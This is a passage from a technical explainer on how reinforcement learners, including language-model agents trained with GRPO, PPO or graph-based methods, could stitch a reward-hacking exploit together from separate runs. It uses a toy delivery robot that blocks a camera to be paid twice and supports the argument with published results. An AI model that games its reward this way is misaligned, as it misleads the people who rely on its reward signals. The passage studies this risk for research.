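Similarity can also join runs that do not fit together. Suppose the robot's box covers only half of the lens, but the network treats the lens as fully covered. The camera will still record the first parcel and end the run, so the robot earns only 1 if it tries to deliver twice. The setup run does not reveal this because the robot stopped after placing the box.

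If the network treats the two scenes as identical, it estimates the value of blocking as 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the real value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The policy therefore chooses blocking over an honest delivery worth 1.

The network may also transfer only part of the value, as the linear model did. The table compares the results when the box really covers the lens and when it only seems to.

| Share of the value of 2 that carries over | Estimated value of blocking | Choice in A | Actual return, lens covered | Actual return, lens half covered |
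|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.9 | Deliver honestly | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.2 | Block the camera | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | Block the camera | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The policy switches to blocking when the share exceeds five-ninths. The log is the same in both situations, so the learner makes the same choice. A high estimated value for an unseen strategy therefore doesn't prove that the strategy works.

One recorded failure could correct the estimate. Suppose the log also contains an attempt to deliver twice behind the half-covering box that earned a reward of 1. In the linear model with two exploit runs, the weight for "dark lens" falls to 5/4 and the weight for "box" becomes −1/4. Delivering twice behind the box is then worth 1, and blocking is worth 0.9, so the robot delivers honestly again.

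*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) found a similar effect in recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Aliasing means representing different states as the same one. When two states had the same best action, networks trained directly to choose actions sometimes merged them and could not learn the best policy. DQN, which learns values, kept the states apart because their rewards differed, and a network that merges them cannot give both accurate values.

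The correction fails if the network has no feature that distinguishes the two scenes. With equal numbers of successful and failed double deliveries, the network would value the action at (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. Blocking would be worth 1.35, so the robot would keep blocking despite the failures in the log.

In that case, the TD errors would at least reveal a problem. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) uses them to find images that a learner has wrongly grouped together. In a deterministic environment without aliasing, all the errors should reach zero once the learner has found the right values, so the method flags any group whose errors vary too much. With a shared value of 1.5, the error would be +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure.

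However, this check would miss the false join in the original setup run. The log contains no attempt at a double delivery behind the half-covering box, so the estimate for blocking equals its target of 1.8, and the TD error stays at zero until the robot tries the plan.

### Why bootstrapping makes some confusions worse

Monte Carlo learning would avoid the false join in this log, and aliasing generally does it less harm.

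*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example with two doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger. The agent can tell the doors apart from outside, but both rooms are dark. With γ = 0.9, the treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger room 0, so the observation "dark" has an average value of 5 if the agent is in each room equally often.

For an agent that goes in, the true value of standing at the treasure door is 9 and the true value of standing at the tiger door is 0. A Monte Carlo learner can learn both values because it uses what happened after each door. A one-step TD learner uses the shared value of "dark" instead, so it gives both doors 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. It has joined the path through the tiger door to the reward behind the treasure door.

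Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) studied how such errors spread from one state to the next in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 100 random trajectories in simulated rooms with walls. In one layout, a reward was available in only one of two separate rooms. The other room should have had a value of zero everywhere, but TD learning gave much of it a positive value. Monte Carlo learning also made errors, but only near the wall.

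They call this leakage propagation and calculate its extent in a simple chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. All the true values are zero, but the network wrongly gives state 0 a value of α, for instance because it resembles a rewarding state on the other side of a wall. From every later state, the agent moves one step away from state 0 with probability *p* and one step towards it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is below one half. TD learning then settles on

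V(s) = α × rˢ, where r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

Here *s* is the number of the state and *r* is the fraction of the error that remains after each step away from state 0. With *p* = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, *r* is about 0.73, so ten states away about 5% of the error remains. With γ = 0.99, *r* is about 0.96 and about 64% remains. The high discount factors that make long setups worthwhile therefore let a mistaken value spread further. Monte Carlo learning would instead give every state except the first its correct value of zero.

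Greydanus and Olah show the same problem by adding a barrier to a grid. A model that measures nearness by straight-line distance confuses states on opposite sides of the barrier, and TD learning amplifies the error far more than Monte Carlo learning does. They suggest relying more on Monte Carlo returns early in training, before the network has learned which states are really close, and more on TD learning later.

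*Bad Habits* (2023) repeats an older observation that useful abstraction, which ignores irrelevant differences between states, and harmful aliasing are "two sides of the same coin". It adds that states that are equivalent under one policy may differ once the agent leaves its usual trajectories. For example, if the robot had always placed the box squarely over the lens, the network could treat "box in front of the camera" as the same as "camera blocked", and the mistake would matter only when the robot put the box down differently.

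### Checking a join before using it

Methods that join trajectories explicitly can test whether the segments fit together. *ASTRO* (2025) learns a representation in which the distance between two states approximates the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. It chooses a target roughly the desired number of steps from the end of one segment, then discards joined sequences whose distances are inconsistent.

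*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) adds short connecting movements to logs of robot demonstrations. Some of these movements connect a failed run to a successful one. The method first looks for candidate pairs of states with similar visual features, though the robot may not be able to get from one to the other. One network then proposes actions to connect the two states, and a second predicts whether those actions will reach the target state.

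On a simulated transport task, policies trained with connections checked by the second network succeeded in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for policies trained with the same number of unchecked connections. Success was also lower without the check on the two other simulated tasks. However, the check still accepted many inaccurate movements. On the three tasks, about 61%, 76% and 78% of the accepted movements ended within 5 centimetres of their target, as measured by the larger of the errors in arm and object position.

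Ordinary Q-learning has no separate stage for such a check because it joins segments within its value updates. If a network wrongly treats a half-covered lens as a blocked one, the next update uses the wrong value without testing whether the robot can deliver twice from that state.

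## Language-model agents whose state is the whole transcript

A language-model agent chooses each action based on everything in its context, which includes its instructions, its own earlier messages and the output of its tools. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of multi-turn language tasks for testing reinforcement learning, therefore treats all the tokens so far (words or parts of words) as the state. This keeps all the information the agent has received, but it removes the states where different trajectories cross, which stitching depends on. A transcript only grows, so two transcripts that differ in one token can never become identical later.

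In the delivery example, state B splits in two, just as it did for a robot that remembered whether it had blocked the camera itself:

| Full history | Next action in the log | Highest Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Camera clear, block, camera blocked | Stop | 0 |
| Camera blocked | Deliver twice | 2 |

Q(A, block) therefore falls from 1.8 to 0, and extra copies of the three runs would not change that.

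Full histories form a tree, so runs can share a beginning and then split but never rejoin. Q-learning can still compare the branches that follow a shared beginning. If the log also held a run in which the robot blocked the camera and then delivered twice, Q-learning would again value blocking at 1.8, but that run would itself be a complete exploit. With a table of full histories and a deterministic environment, Q-learning can give a high value only to a strategy that some logged run carried out from start to finish, so someone who read every run would have seen it.

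Language models use neural networks instead of such a table, and a network may treat two different transcripts as similar. This would allow the generalised stitching described in the previous section.

### How much data full histories need

Hong and colleagues analyse what offline learning loses when histories replace states. In their observation-history decision process, the state at step *h* is the list of observations and actions so far, [o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₕ]. Each action adds itself and the next observation to the list. They then study a learner that bootstraps over these lists and subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with little data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its expected shortfall from the best policy is at most about

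√(C* × M × H³ / N) + C* × M × H² / N

Here M is the number of possible histories, H is the length of a run and N is the number of logged steps. C* measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action after a given history and how often that combination occurs in the log.

To keep the bound constant, N has to grow in proportion to M, and M grows exponentially with the length of the run. A tool can return far more than two different outputs, but even if the environment can return only two different observations, there are at least 1,024 histories after 10 steps and over a million after 20. Going from 10 steps to 20 therefore multiplies the data requirement by about a thousand, even without the factor of H³.

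In the delivery example, the obstacle is C*. If the states are A and B, blocking and the double delivery each make up half of the exploit's steps and a quarter of the four logged steps, so C* is 2. If the states are histories, the log contains no double delivery after blocking, so no finite C* exists, and more runs of the same three kinds would not change that.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the learner can only act at random after a history it has never seen. Hong and colleagues point out that no offline algorithm can avoid this problem without some assumption about how it generalises to new histories.

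### Summaries that let transcripts meet again

Much of a history is usually irrelevant to what the agent should do next. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Two players who make the same two guesses in opposite order have different transcripts but the same information.

Hong and colleagues formalize this idea by assuming that there is a much smaller set of summaries, and that every history has a summary whose best achievable value is within ε of the history's own. If a learner uses the summaries as its states, the number of summaries replaces M in its bound, and the bound gains an error term of 2H × (ε + the error in the learner's learned measure of similarity).

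In the delivery example, both histories that end in B can share the summary "camera blocked". The best achievable return from each is 2, so ε is 0 and the summary restores the crossing state. If the summary also applied to the half-covered lens, where the best return is 1, any single value would be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the cases. With runs of two steps, the error term would then be at least 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, as much as the exploit earns.

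To find suitable summaries, the paper uses a bisimulation metric, a distance between histories based on what happens after them:

d(τ, τ') = |r(τ) − r(τ')| + W(P(·|τ), P(·|τ'))

Here τ and τ' are two histories, r is the expected next reward under a given policy, and P is the probability distribution over what comes next. The Wasserstein distance W measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Two histories are close if the policy earns the same reward after both and they lead to similar futures.

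The bisimulation loss trains the network to place histories at these distances from one another in its internal representation. The true rewards, the environment's behaviour and the best policy are unknown, so the method uses learned predictions and the current policy instead.

On the delivery log, those predictions would have to connect the two histories without direct evidence. If the current policy delivers twice whenever the camera is blocked, the two histories should be at distance 0. But the log shows only a stop after the robot blocked the camera, so the reward model has no example of a double delivery there. The loss pulls the histories together if the model predicts 2 by analogy with the exploit run, and pushes them apart if it predicts 0. The bisimulation loss can therefore strengthen a correct analogy, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

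### Navigation and Wordle with full histories

Hong and colleagues first tested the bisimulation loss on a 10 × 10 grid where the goal's position depends on the agent's earlier route. Going down from the start moves the goal to a place surrounded by lava, while going right moves it to a safe place. Half of the logged runs were random, and the other half mostly took the dangerous route. Imitating the best quarter of the runs reproduced the dangerous route. An agent trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) aimed for the safe goal but often went down instead of right. Adding the loss to CQL made the agent always take the correct path.

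In the second test, the agent had to find a piece of armour in an eight-room maze in ViZDoom, a first-person game. Half of the runs were random, and half came from a trained policy that succeeded 60% of the time. A score of 1 corresponds roughly to success in every attempt.

| Method | Random start | Start in the farthest room |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Imitation of the best 40% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
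| CQL | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| CQL with bisimulation loss | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The loss helped more when the agent started in the farthest room, where histories are longest. This fits the theory but is modest evidence of stitching, because from random starts CQL succeeded only slightly more often than the better of the policies that produced its data.

For Wordle, the researchers used a transformer with GPT-2's architecture but not its pretrained weights. The score is minus the number of wrong guesses. Imitation scored −2.83, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) scored −2.21, and ILQL with an added bisimulation loss scored −2.19, which is no clear improvement. During ordinary ILQL training, the bisimulation loss fell steadily even though the training objective did not target it, so the network had apparently learned to ignore irrelevant differences between transcripts. A learner that reads the full transcript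 can therefore recover something like a state, at least in a game with short transcripts and a few simple rules.

### Does taking the maximum help language models?

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILQL, which adapts implicit Q-learning to text. Each token is an action. A transformer reads the history and predicts Q and V at every token, using bootstrapped targets and an expectile that favours the better continuations. To generate text, ILQL adds a multiple of Q − V to the log-probabilities of a second model that imitates the data. This keeps the text close to the data but shifts it towards tokens with a higher predicted value.

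They compared ILQL with a "single-step" method that differs only in using τ = 0.5, which makes it average over the logged continuations. Both methods bootstrap, so the comparison tests the effect of maximisation.

In the paper's film review example, most of the positive sentences in the data begin "The movie was" and most of the negative ones begin "The movie wasn't", but the most strongly positive ones also begin "The movie wasn't". A learner that averages over outcomes avoids that opening because many negative sentences begin with it. ILQL can value the opening by its best continuation instead.

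Snell and colleagues built a Wordle dataset with the same structure. A strong player supplied 9% of the games. Another 45.5% came from a player that made the same first two guesses and then wasted its turns repeating them, and the remaining 45.5% came from a mediocre player. So only about one in six games with the strong opening continued well. ILQL learned to prefer the strong opening, while the single-step method preferred the mediocre player's choices.

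This result is possible even when the state is the exact history. The strong player and the saboteur make the same first two guesses, so their histories are identical up to that point and what follows can be compared. The log also contains complete strong games, so the result does not depend on combining transcripts that began differently, as the delivery exploit does.

ILQL had a small advantage on 214,930 games that people posted on Twitter, scoring −2.13 against −2.23 for the single-step method and −2.61 for imitation. The posts showed only the colours, so the researchers filled in words that fitted them.

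Maximisation also helped more when the reward differed from what the people in the data had been trying to do. In another task, an agent asked questions about a hidden image. When the reward was only for identifying the image, the logged conversations were already close to optimal, and ILQL scored −5.21 and the single-step method −5.14. The researchers then penalised questions that drew a yes or no, which the logged questioners had made no effort to avoid. ILQL now scored −5.57 and the single-step method −5.91, and with a stricter penalty the scores were −6.57 and −7.63. An exploitable reward could also make maximisation more useful, because honest runs would contain only occasional pieces of the behaviour that it favours. Taking the maximum was not enough by itself, though, since a token-level version of CQL scored −7.32 under the first penalty, worse than the single-step method's −5.91.

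### Stitching tasks in LMRL Gym

Abdulhai and colleagues compared Monte Carlo learning, ILQL and PPO on a wider range of tasks. They designed the mazes, text navigation, Wordle and chess tasks partly to test stitching, by including many poor runs in the data. The Monte Carlo learner and ILQL learned from a fixed log, while PPO collected new runs. In the table, 50 is the average score in the logged data and 100 is the highest possible score.

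| Task | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location given | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Text navigation, location given | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Text navigation, location hidden | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
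| Guess My City | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL did much better than Monte Carlo learning in the mazes and in text navigation, where different routes lead to the same place. The simpler Monte Carlo method did better in the chess endgames and in all three dialogue tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that TD learning is harder to scale to complex language.

Hiding the agent's location makes the transcript more important, because the agent has to work out where it is from its earlier moves. In the maze, hiding the location lowered ILQL's score by 23.6 points and Monte Carlo learning's by 22.6, so the difficulty was not specific to stitching. In text navigation, it lowered ILQL's score by 8.1 points and Monte Carlo learning's by only 0.3, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

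These tasks measure learning from poor data in general, not just strict stitching. About 11% of the logged maze runs and 26% of the navigation runs succeeded, so the learners also had complete successes to learn from.

### Value learning without a new output layer

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) proposes two reasons why Q-learning has scaled poorly to language models. The learner has to fit targets that move as its estimates change. It also needs a new output layer for the values, which starts from random weights and doesn't use the model's pretrained probabilities.

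Q-SFT stores values in those probabilities instead. Training resembles ordinary next-token prediction, except that each logged token has a weight equal to its bootstrapped target:

weight = r + γ × max p(a'|s') / β(a'|s')

Here *p* is the probability the model learns to assign to a token, and β is the token's frequency in the data. *p* is roughly β times the token's value. For a token with a frequency of 0.2 and a value of 0.5, *p* is about 0.1, and dividing by 0.2 recovers the value. The method assumes that total returns do not exceed 1.

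On Twenty Questions, Q-SFT scored −13.1, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. On Wordle it scored −2.11, slightly below ILQL's −2.08. The clearest difference was in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does tasks such as cleaning or cooling an object.

| ALFWorld task | Imitation | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 38% | 28% | 39% |
| Examine an object | 15% | 7% | 21% |
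| Clean an object | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Heat an object | 11% | 5% | 14% |
| Cool an object | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Place two objects | 18% | 15% | 21% |

ILQL did worse than plain imitation on four of the six tasks and no better on a fifth, even though bootstrapping should have helped it learn from the failed runs. Q-SFT shows that value learning can work on such tasks, but its success in the comparison could come from stitching, better use of pretraining, or both.

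*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) controlled the data more strictly by training a transformer only on suboptimal runs. The transformer infers its task from a short record of recent steps in its context, without changing its weights. With Q-learning, it earned higher returns than the best run in its data. The same model without Q-learning did not, and neither did an earlier supervised method.

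Liu and colleagues treat a return higher than the best logged run's as strong evidence of stitching. It rules out simple copying but does not identify the cause, because Decision Transformer also beat the best logged run on a small grid without learning values. The experiment that removed Q-learning is more informative. However, the tasks were grid navigation and simulated robots, and the model received the current state as a separate input, so it did not have to find a shared state inside two long transcripts.

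### How developers train language-model agents now

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a field that mainly uses on-policy policy gradients, which raise or lower the probability of the agent's recent actions according to how well they turned out. It describes GRPO, which has no learned value function, as "rapidly becoming the standard" for agents. Current training methods mostly do not use replayed logs or Q-learning.

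GRPO samples a group of complete runs for the same task and compares their total rewards:

advantage = (reward of the run − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage. Suppose the delivery robot makes four runs from A. In three it delivers honestly, and in one it blocks the camera and stops. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so blocking gets an advantage of −1.73. An exploit run that started in B doesn't change this, because it belongs to a different group. If the robot had blocked the camera and then delivered twice in the fourth run, the average would be 1.25, and both steps of the exploit would get +1.73. GRPO can therefore reinforce a complete exploit quickly, but it gives the setup no credit until one occurs.

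PPO, which normally includes a learned critic, is still widely used to train language models, according to *TRCA* (2026). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, explains that many developers have moved away from critics because it is very hard to train a network to read thousands of tokens and output one reliable number. In ALFWorld results collected in *GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), PPO with a critic succeeded in 54.4% of attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did better, succeeding in 80.4% of attempts compared with 73.2% for GRPO. The PPO figures came from an earlier paper, so small differences between the two methods may reflect the set-up.

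A PPO critic can in principle carry value from one transcript to another. Suppose the critic values A at 1 and, because it has seen runs that began with the camera blocked, values the transcript after blocking at 2. If the robot blocks the camera and then stops, the usual mixture of bootstrapped and observed returns gives blocking an advantage of

1.8(1 − λ) − 1

The advantage is positive only if λ is below 4/9, the same threshold as for the λ-return earlier. The critic also estimates the return the current policy will earn, rather than the best possible return. Its estimate would reach 2 only if it predicted that the agent would deliver twice after blocking the camera.

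PPO usually discards its runs soon after using them. In the experiments of *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent and the critic each made a single pass over every new batch. Some stitching across batches is still possible because the critic's weights retain what it learned from earlier ones. A value learned from a discarded run can therefore influence the advantage of an action in a new run.

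These accounts cover published research and don't give exact shares for each method. They are weaker evidence about commercial models, whose developers may train them differently. For the standard published methods, though, it is fairly clear that a stitched exploit is unlikely to come from GRPO's advantage estimates and is possible but not especially likely with a PPO critic.

### New methods that merge states across runs

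Several papers from 2026 deliberately restore crossing states, because whole-run rewards are wasteful. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress, while about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not. GRPO penalises the steps that made progress in failed runs and rewards the steps that made none in successful runs.

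An earlier method, GiGPO, compares actions that different runs took in the same environment state. *RewardFlow* (2026) explains that GiGPO still scores each action by the return of the run it came from. In the delivery example, it would therefore give no credit for blocking if the run then stopped.

Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, goes further. It merges identical states from all the runs in a group into one graph and calculates each state's distance to success:

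d(s) = the minimum, over the recorded actions, of (cost of the action + d(s'))

This has the same structure as Q-learning, but it minimizes cost instead of maximizing value. A state's distance to success depends on the next state's distance, whichever run recorded the step. An action that leads closer to success gets a higher score, even if its own run failed.

The worked example in GraphGPO is a case of stitching. In one run, the agent goes straight to a useful state and then makes a mistake that leads to failure. In another, it reaches the same state by a detour and succeeds. GraphGPO joins the first step of the failed run to the last step of the successful one and calculates that the start is two steps from success, although neither run took that route.

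The same calculation could give credit to a setup action. Suppose only a double delivery counts as success. In one run from A, the robot blocks the camera and stops. In another, it knocks a box in front of the camera while fetching a parcel, then delivers twice. If the blocked camera looks the same in both runs, GraphGPO places blocking one step away from success. GraphGPO also adds an advantage based on each run's outcome. Because the first run failed, the total credit for blocking in that run could still be negative.

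GAGPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, averages the returns of all visits to the same state and then bootstraps from that average. Suppose a third run delivers one parcel honestly, for a reward of 1. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, the blocked camera has a value of (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, and the start has a value of (0 + 1.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.97. Before GAGPO rescales the results, the advantage of blocking in the first run is

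0.95 × 1 − 0.97 + 0.76 × (0 − 1) ≈ −0.78

A Monte Carlo estimate would be −0.97. Bootstrapping reduces the penalty for blocking but does not turn it into a reward, mainly because the estimate still includes most of the run's own bad outcome.

Zhu and colleagues report that GAGPO had a higher success rate than GiGPO on ALFWorld, at 93.5% versus 88.1% with the smaller model and 95.6% versus 88.8% with the larger one. This suggests that passing value between runs helps language-model agents, although GAGPO also differs from GiGPO in other parts of its update.

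ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop that the paper also used, return the same text whenever the same situation occurs, so GAGPO can find shared states by exact text matching. Other methods define a state more broadly. *MileGPO* (2026) converts observations to a standard form so that runs with different histories can share a state, and *Back to the Definition* (2026) combines states that are similar but not identical.

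Matching only the current observation can also join runs whose environments differ. Two coding agents that list the same folder see the same text, even if one of them has changed the contents of a file. RewardFlow reduces this risk by including relevant parts of the history in the state, but runs then share fewer states.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) proposes giving the model an explicit current state after each action, whereas current training mostly uses the sequence of past actions as the state. For a coding agent, the state would be the present version of the code rather than the list of edits that produced it. Two agents that reached the same code by different edits would then share a state, so a bootstrapping learner could pass value between their runs. This would make honest learning more efficient, but it would also make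 it easier to join the setup from one run to the exploit from another.

### Other ways to combine separate runs

A language-model agent can combine pieces of separate runs even if no part of its training bootstraps, partly because the same weights produce its behaviour in every transcript. Suppose GRPO rewards runs that start with a blocked camera and end in a double delivery. The agent becomes more likely to deliver twice whenever it sees a blocked camera, including one it blocked itself. The next time it happens to block the camera, it may complete the exploit by delivering twice, and GRPO will then reward both steps.

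The result resembles a stitched strategy, but blocking receives no credit until the agent has sampled a complete exploit, as in the online Monte Carlo example.

A model that has read about cameras and delivery records during pretraining may also work out the whole exploit on its first attempt, before it has received any reward. Prompted models can already do well at tasks for which other models need training. In LMRL Gym, GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt scored 95.7 on Twenty Questions and 92.3 on Guess My City, more than any of the trained models. GPT-3.5 had generated the original conversations for both tasks, which may have helped. In experiments with models of different sizes trained on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT benefited more than ILQL from a larger pretrained model.

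An agent could also read records of earlier runs in its context and combine them by reasoning. If its notes describe how to block the camera and separately mention that a blocked camera allows double deliveries, it can combine the two into a plan without any change to its weights, and without a training target that passes a value from one to the other.

The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If the agent plans the exploit before training on either run, prior knowledge is enough to explain it. If training makes blocking more common only after the first complete exploit, whole-run rewards are the more likely cause. A rise in blocking before any complete exploit would fit bootstrapping better, particularly if it disappeared when the researchers removed the reward for the double delivery from the other runs. Generalisation through shared weights could produce a similar rise,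 so the researchers would also need to compare training with and without bootstrapped targets.

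## How missing data, value errors and pessimism block a stitched exploit

A learner can fail to join a setup from one run to an exploit from another, even when the runs share a state. The log may lack one of the steps, errors may distort the setup's value, or the learner may be designed to lower that value when it has too few examples. These obstacles also hinder useful strategies, so researchers are working to remove several of them.

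### Every step has to be in the log

A learner can find the delivery exploit only if the log contains both of its steps, though the steps can come from different runs. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) assumes the same kind of coverage for the best policy, requiring the ratio that Hong and colleagues call C* to be finite. When the reward is faulty, the policy with the highest reward may be an exploit.

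This condition is much easier to meet than one that requires a complete run, because the chance of recording a whole strategy by luck falls exponentially with its length.

Expert data can therefore prevent an exploit by omitting its steps. A thousand runs by a robot that always delivers honestly contain no example of blocking the camera. Data from a clumsy or random robot is more likely to include one.

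Broad data also helps with legitimate tasks. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* compared four sources of training data for job-shop scheduling, where a factory assigns operations to machines and tries to finish as early as possible. In the table, coverage is the number of different state-action pairs relative to the first source, and a gap is the percentage by which a schedule's finishing time exceeds the best known or reference time.

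| Source of the logged schedules | Coverage | Average quality (0 to 1) | Best gap of the source | Gap of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispatching rules | 1.0 | 0.58 | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 0.89 | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Both of these | 4.0 | 0.81 | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 0.58 | 28.2% | 10.7% |

The random schedules were poor, but the policy trained on them was the best of the four. Across these and other datasets, coverage had a strong negative correlation with the gap (−0.95), while average quality had no significant correlation with it. Random choices let the learner compare the results of many different actions in the same state, including bad ones.

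But the advantage was small. In a separate test that trained on the smallest problems, all four sources gave gaps between 11.6% and 11.9%. The advantage also depended on two features of scheduling. The reward after each step exactly measures the delay that step causes, and all runs for a given problem have the same length. When the researchers ended runs early at random, the gap rose to 39.1% with random data and 27.4% with dispatching rules. When the whole reward came at the end, random data lost its lead over the genetic algorithm. A multi-step exploit usually resembles this last case, because its setup earns no reward until later.

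### Each estimate inherits the errors of the next

Even with every step in the log, the value of the exploit has to travel back to the first setup action. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show exactly how errors add up along the way. Consider a fixed sequence of H steps without discounting, where the learner knows the final value. Let Qₜ be its estimate at step *t*, and let eₜ be the one-step error, the difference between that estimate and its target:

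eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values satisfy the same equation with an error of zero. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that eₜ is the value error at step *t* minus the value error at step *t* + 1. Adding up these differences gives

value error at step *t* = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

If the one-step errors all have the same sign, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) uses this worst case to bound the total error at Dε for D bootstraps with errors of at most ε each. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

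Suppose the camera exploit takes 100 steps and is still worth 2, against 1 for an honest delivery, with no discounting. If each step adds a random error of typical size 0.1, the typical error in the exploit's estimated value at the start is 0.1 × √100 = 1. If the errors are normally distributed and the honest delivery's value is accurate, the learner will wrongly rank the exploit below the honest delivery about 16% of the time. If the learner instead underestimates the value by 0.1 at every step, 11 steps are enough to make the exploit look worse than the honest delivery. These accumulated errors are hard to detect from the training loss, because it measures only the one-step errors, and an average squared error of 0.01 looks small.

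In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated combination lock. The agent moves along a line of 256 to 4,096 states. Each state has one correct action, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that uses 64-step targets. The two had similar one-step errors, but the one-step learner's values were much less accurate, and their accuracy fell with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower updates helped little or not at all.

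In a similar test, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step learner's value error increased about a thousandfold when the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. Having eight times as many errors of the same size could not explain that increase, so the individual errors must have grown too.

### A billion steps of data were not enough

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data would solve the problem. They generated logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps for four simulated robot tasks:

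- rearranging eight cubes;
- solving a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 buttons;
- solving the same puzzle with 24 buttons;
- steering a humanoid through a giant maze.

The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. They gave the agents exact state descriptions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might lie outside the data. Agents trained on data from the same collection scripts had also learned good policies on versions of the tasks with fewer cubes or buttons.

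None of the four standard methods, including implicit Q-learning and plain imitation, solved all the tasks, even with a log of a billion steps. All four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving long before the log reached its full size. A network with 591 million parameters, about 35 times larger than the original, helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive RL*, later used the billion-step logs for three of these tasks and reported average success rates in percent:

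| Method | Humanoid maze | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| One-step TD | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Monte Carlo | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

Monte Carlo learning did far better than one-step TD on the same data, which supports the explanation that bootstrapping errors accumulate. On tasks this long, a one-step learner might miss an exploit even if the log contains each of its steps many times. This protection is accidental, though, because it depends on the learner doing badly on long tasks in general.

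### Shortening the chain of estimates

The simplest remedy is to use longer targets. With 64-step targets, a 4,096-step task needs 64 bootstraps instead of 4,096. In Park and colleagues' 2025 experiments, *n*-step targets substantially improved results on many tasks. Their method, SHARSA, chooses an intermediate state several steps ahead, then uses a second policy to reach it. Only SHARSA and a close variant achieved meaningful success on all four tasks, though they did not master them all.

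Longer targets also make stitching harder, because they include the logged actions that the learner should replace. In the setup run, a two-step target gives blocking a value of 0 because the robot stopped afterwards. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared value error at the start as

(H / n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × Ā²

where L is the average squared error in fitting the *n*-step targets and Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions, which is negative if they are worse than the policy's own. The first term falls as *n* grows and the second rises. For H = 100, L = 0.01 and Ā = −0.01, the total is 1 with one-step targets, 0.75 with two-step targets and 0.91 with ten-step targets.

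Their method, HQL, chooses the length separately at each step. Like Watkins's Q(λ), it follows the logged run until an action fails a test. In HQL, an action passes if the critic rates it at least as highly as the best of several actions proposed by an imitation policy. Blocking again gets its full value of 1.8 if the imitation policy has proposed delivering twice in B.

On six groups of long robot tasks, HQL succeeded in 74% of attempts after offline and then online training, compared with 49% for the best ordinary TD method. Using the same long targets without the test gave the worst results on average. About 77% of HQL's targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and the rest covered three to six.

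*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the usual targets but adds a penalty when the learned values violate inequalities that should hold over several steps. This method reached 62% in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

### Joining long routes from both ends

Divide-and-conquer methods shorten the chain much more. They apply to tasks where an agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If reaching goal *g* from state *s* takes *d* steps, the value is γᵈ, so the values of two consecutive segments multiply:

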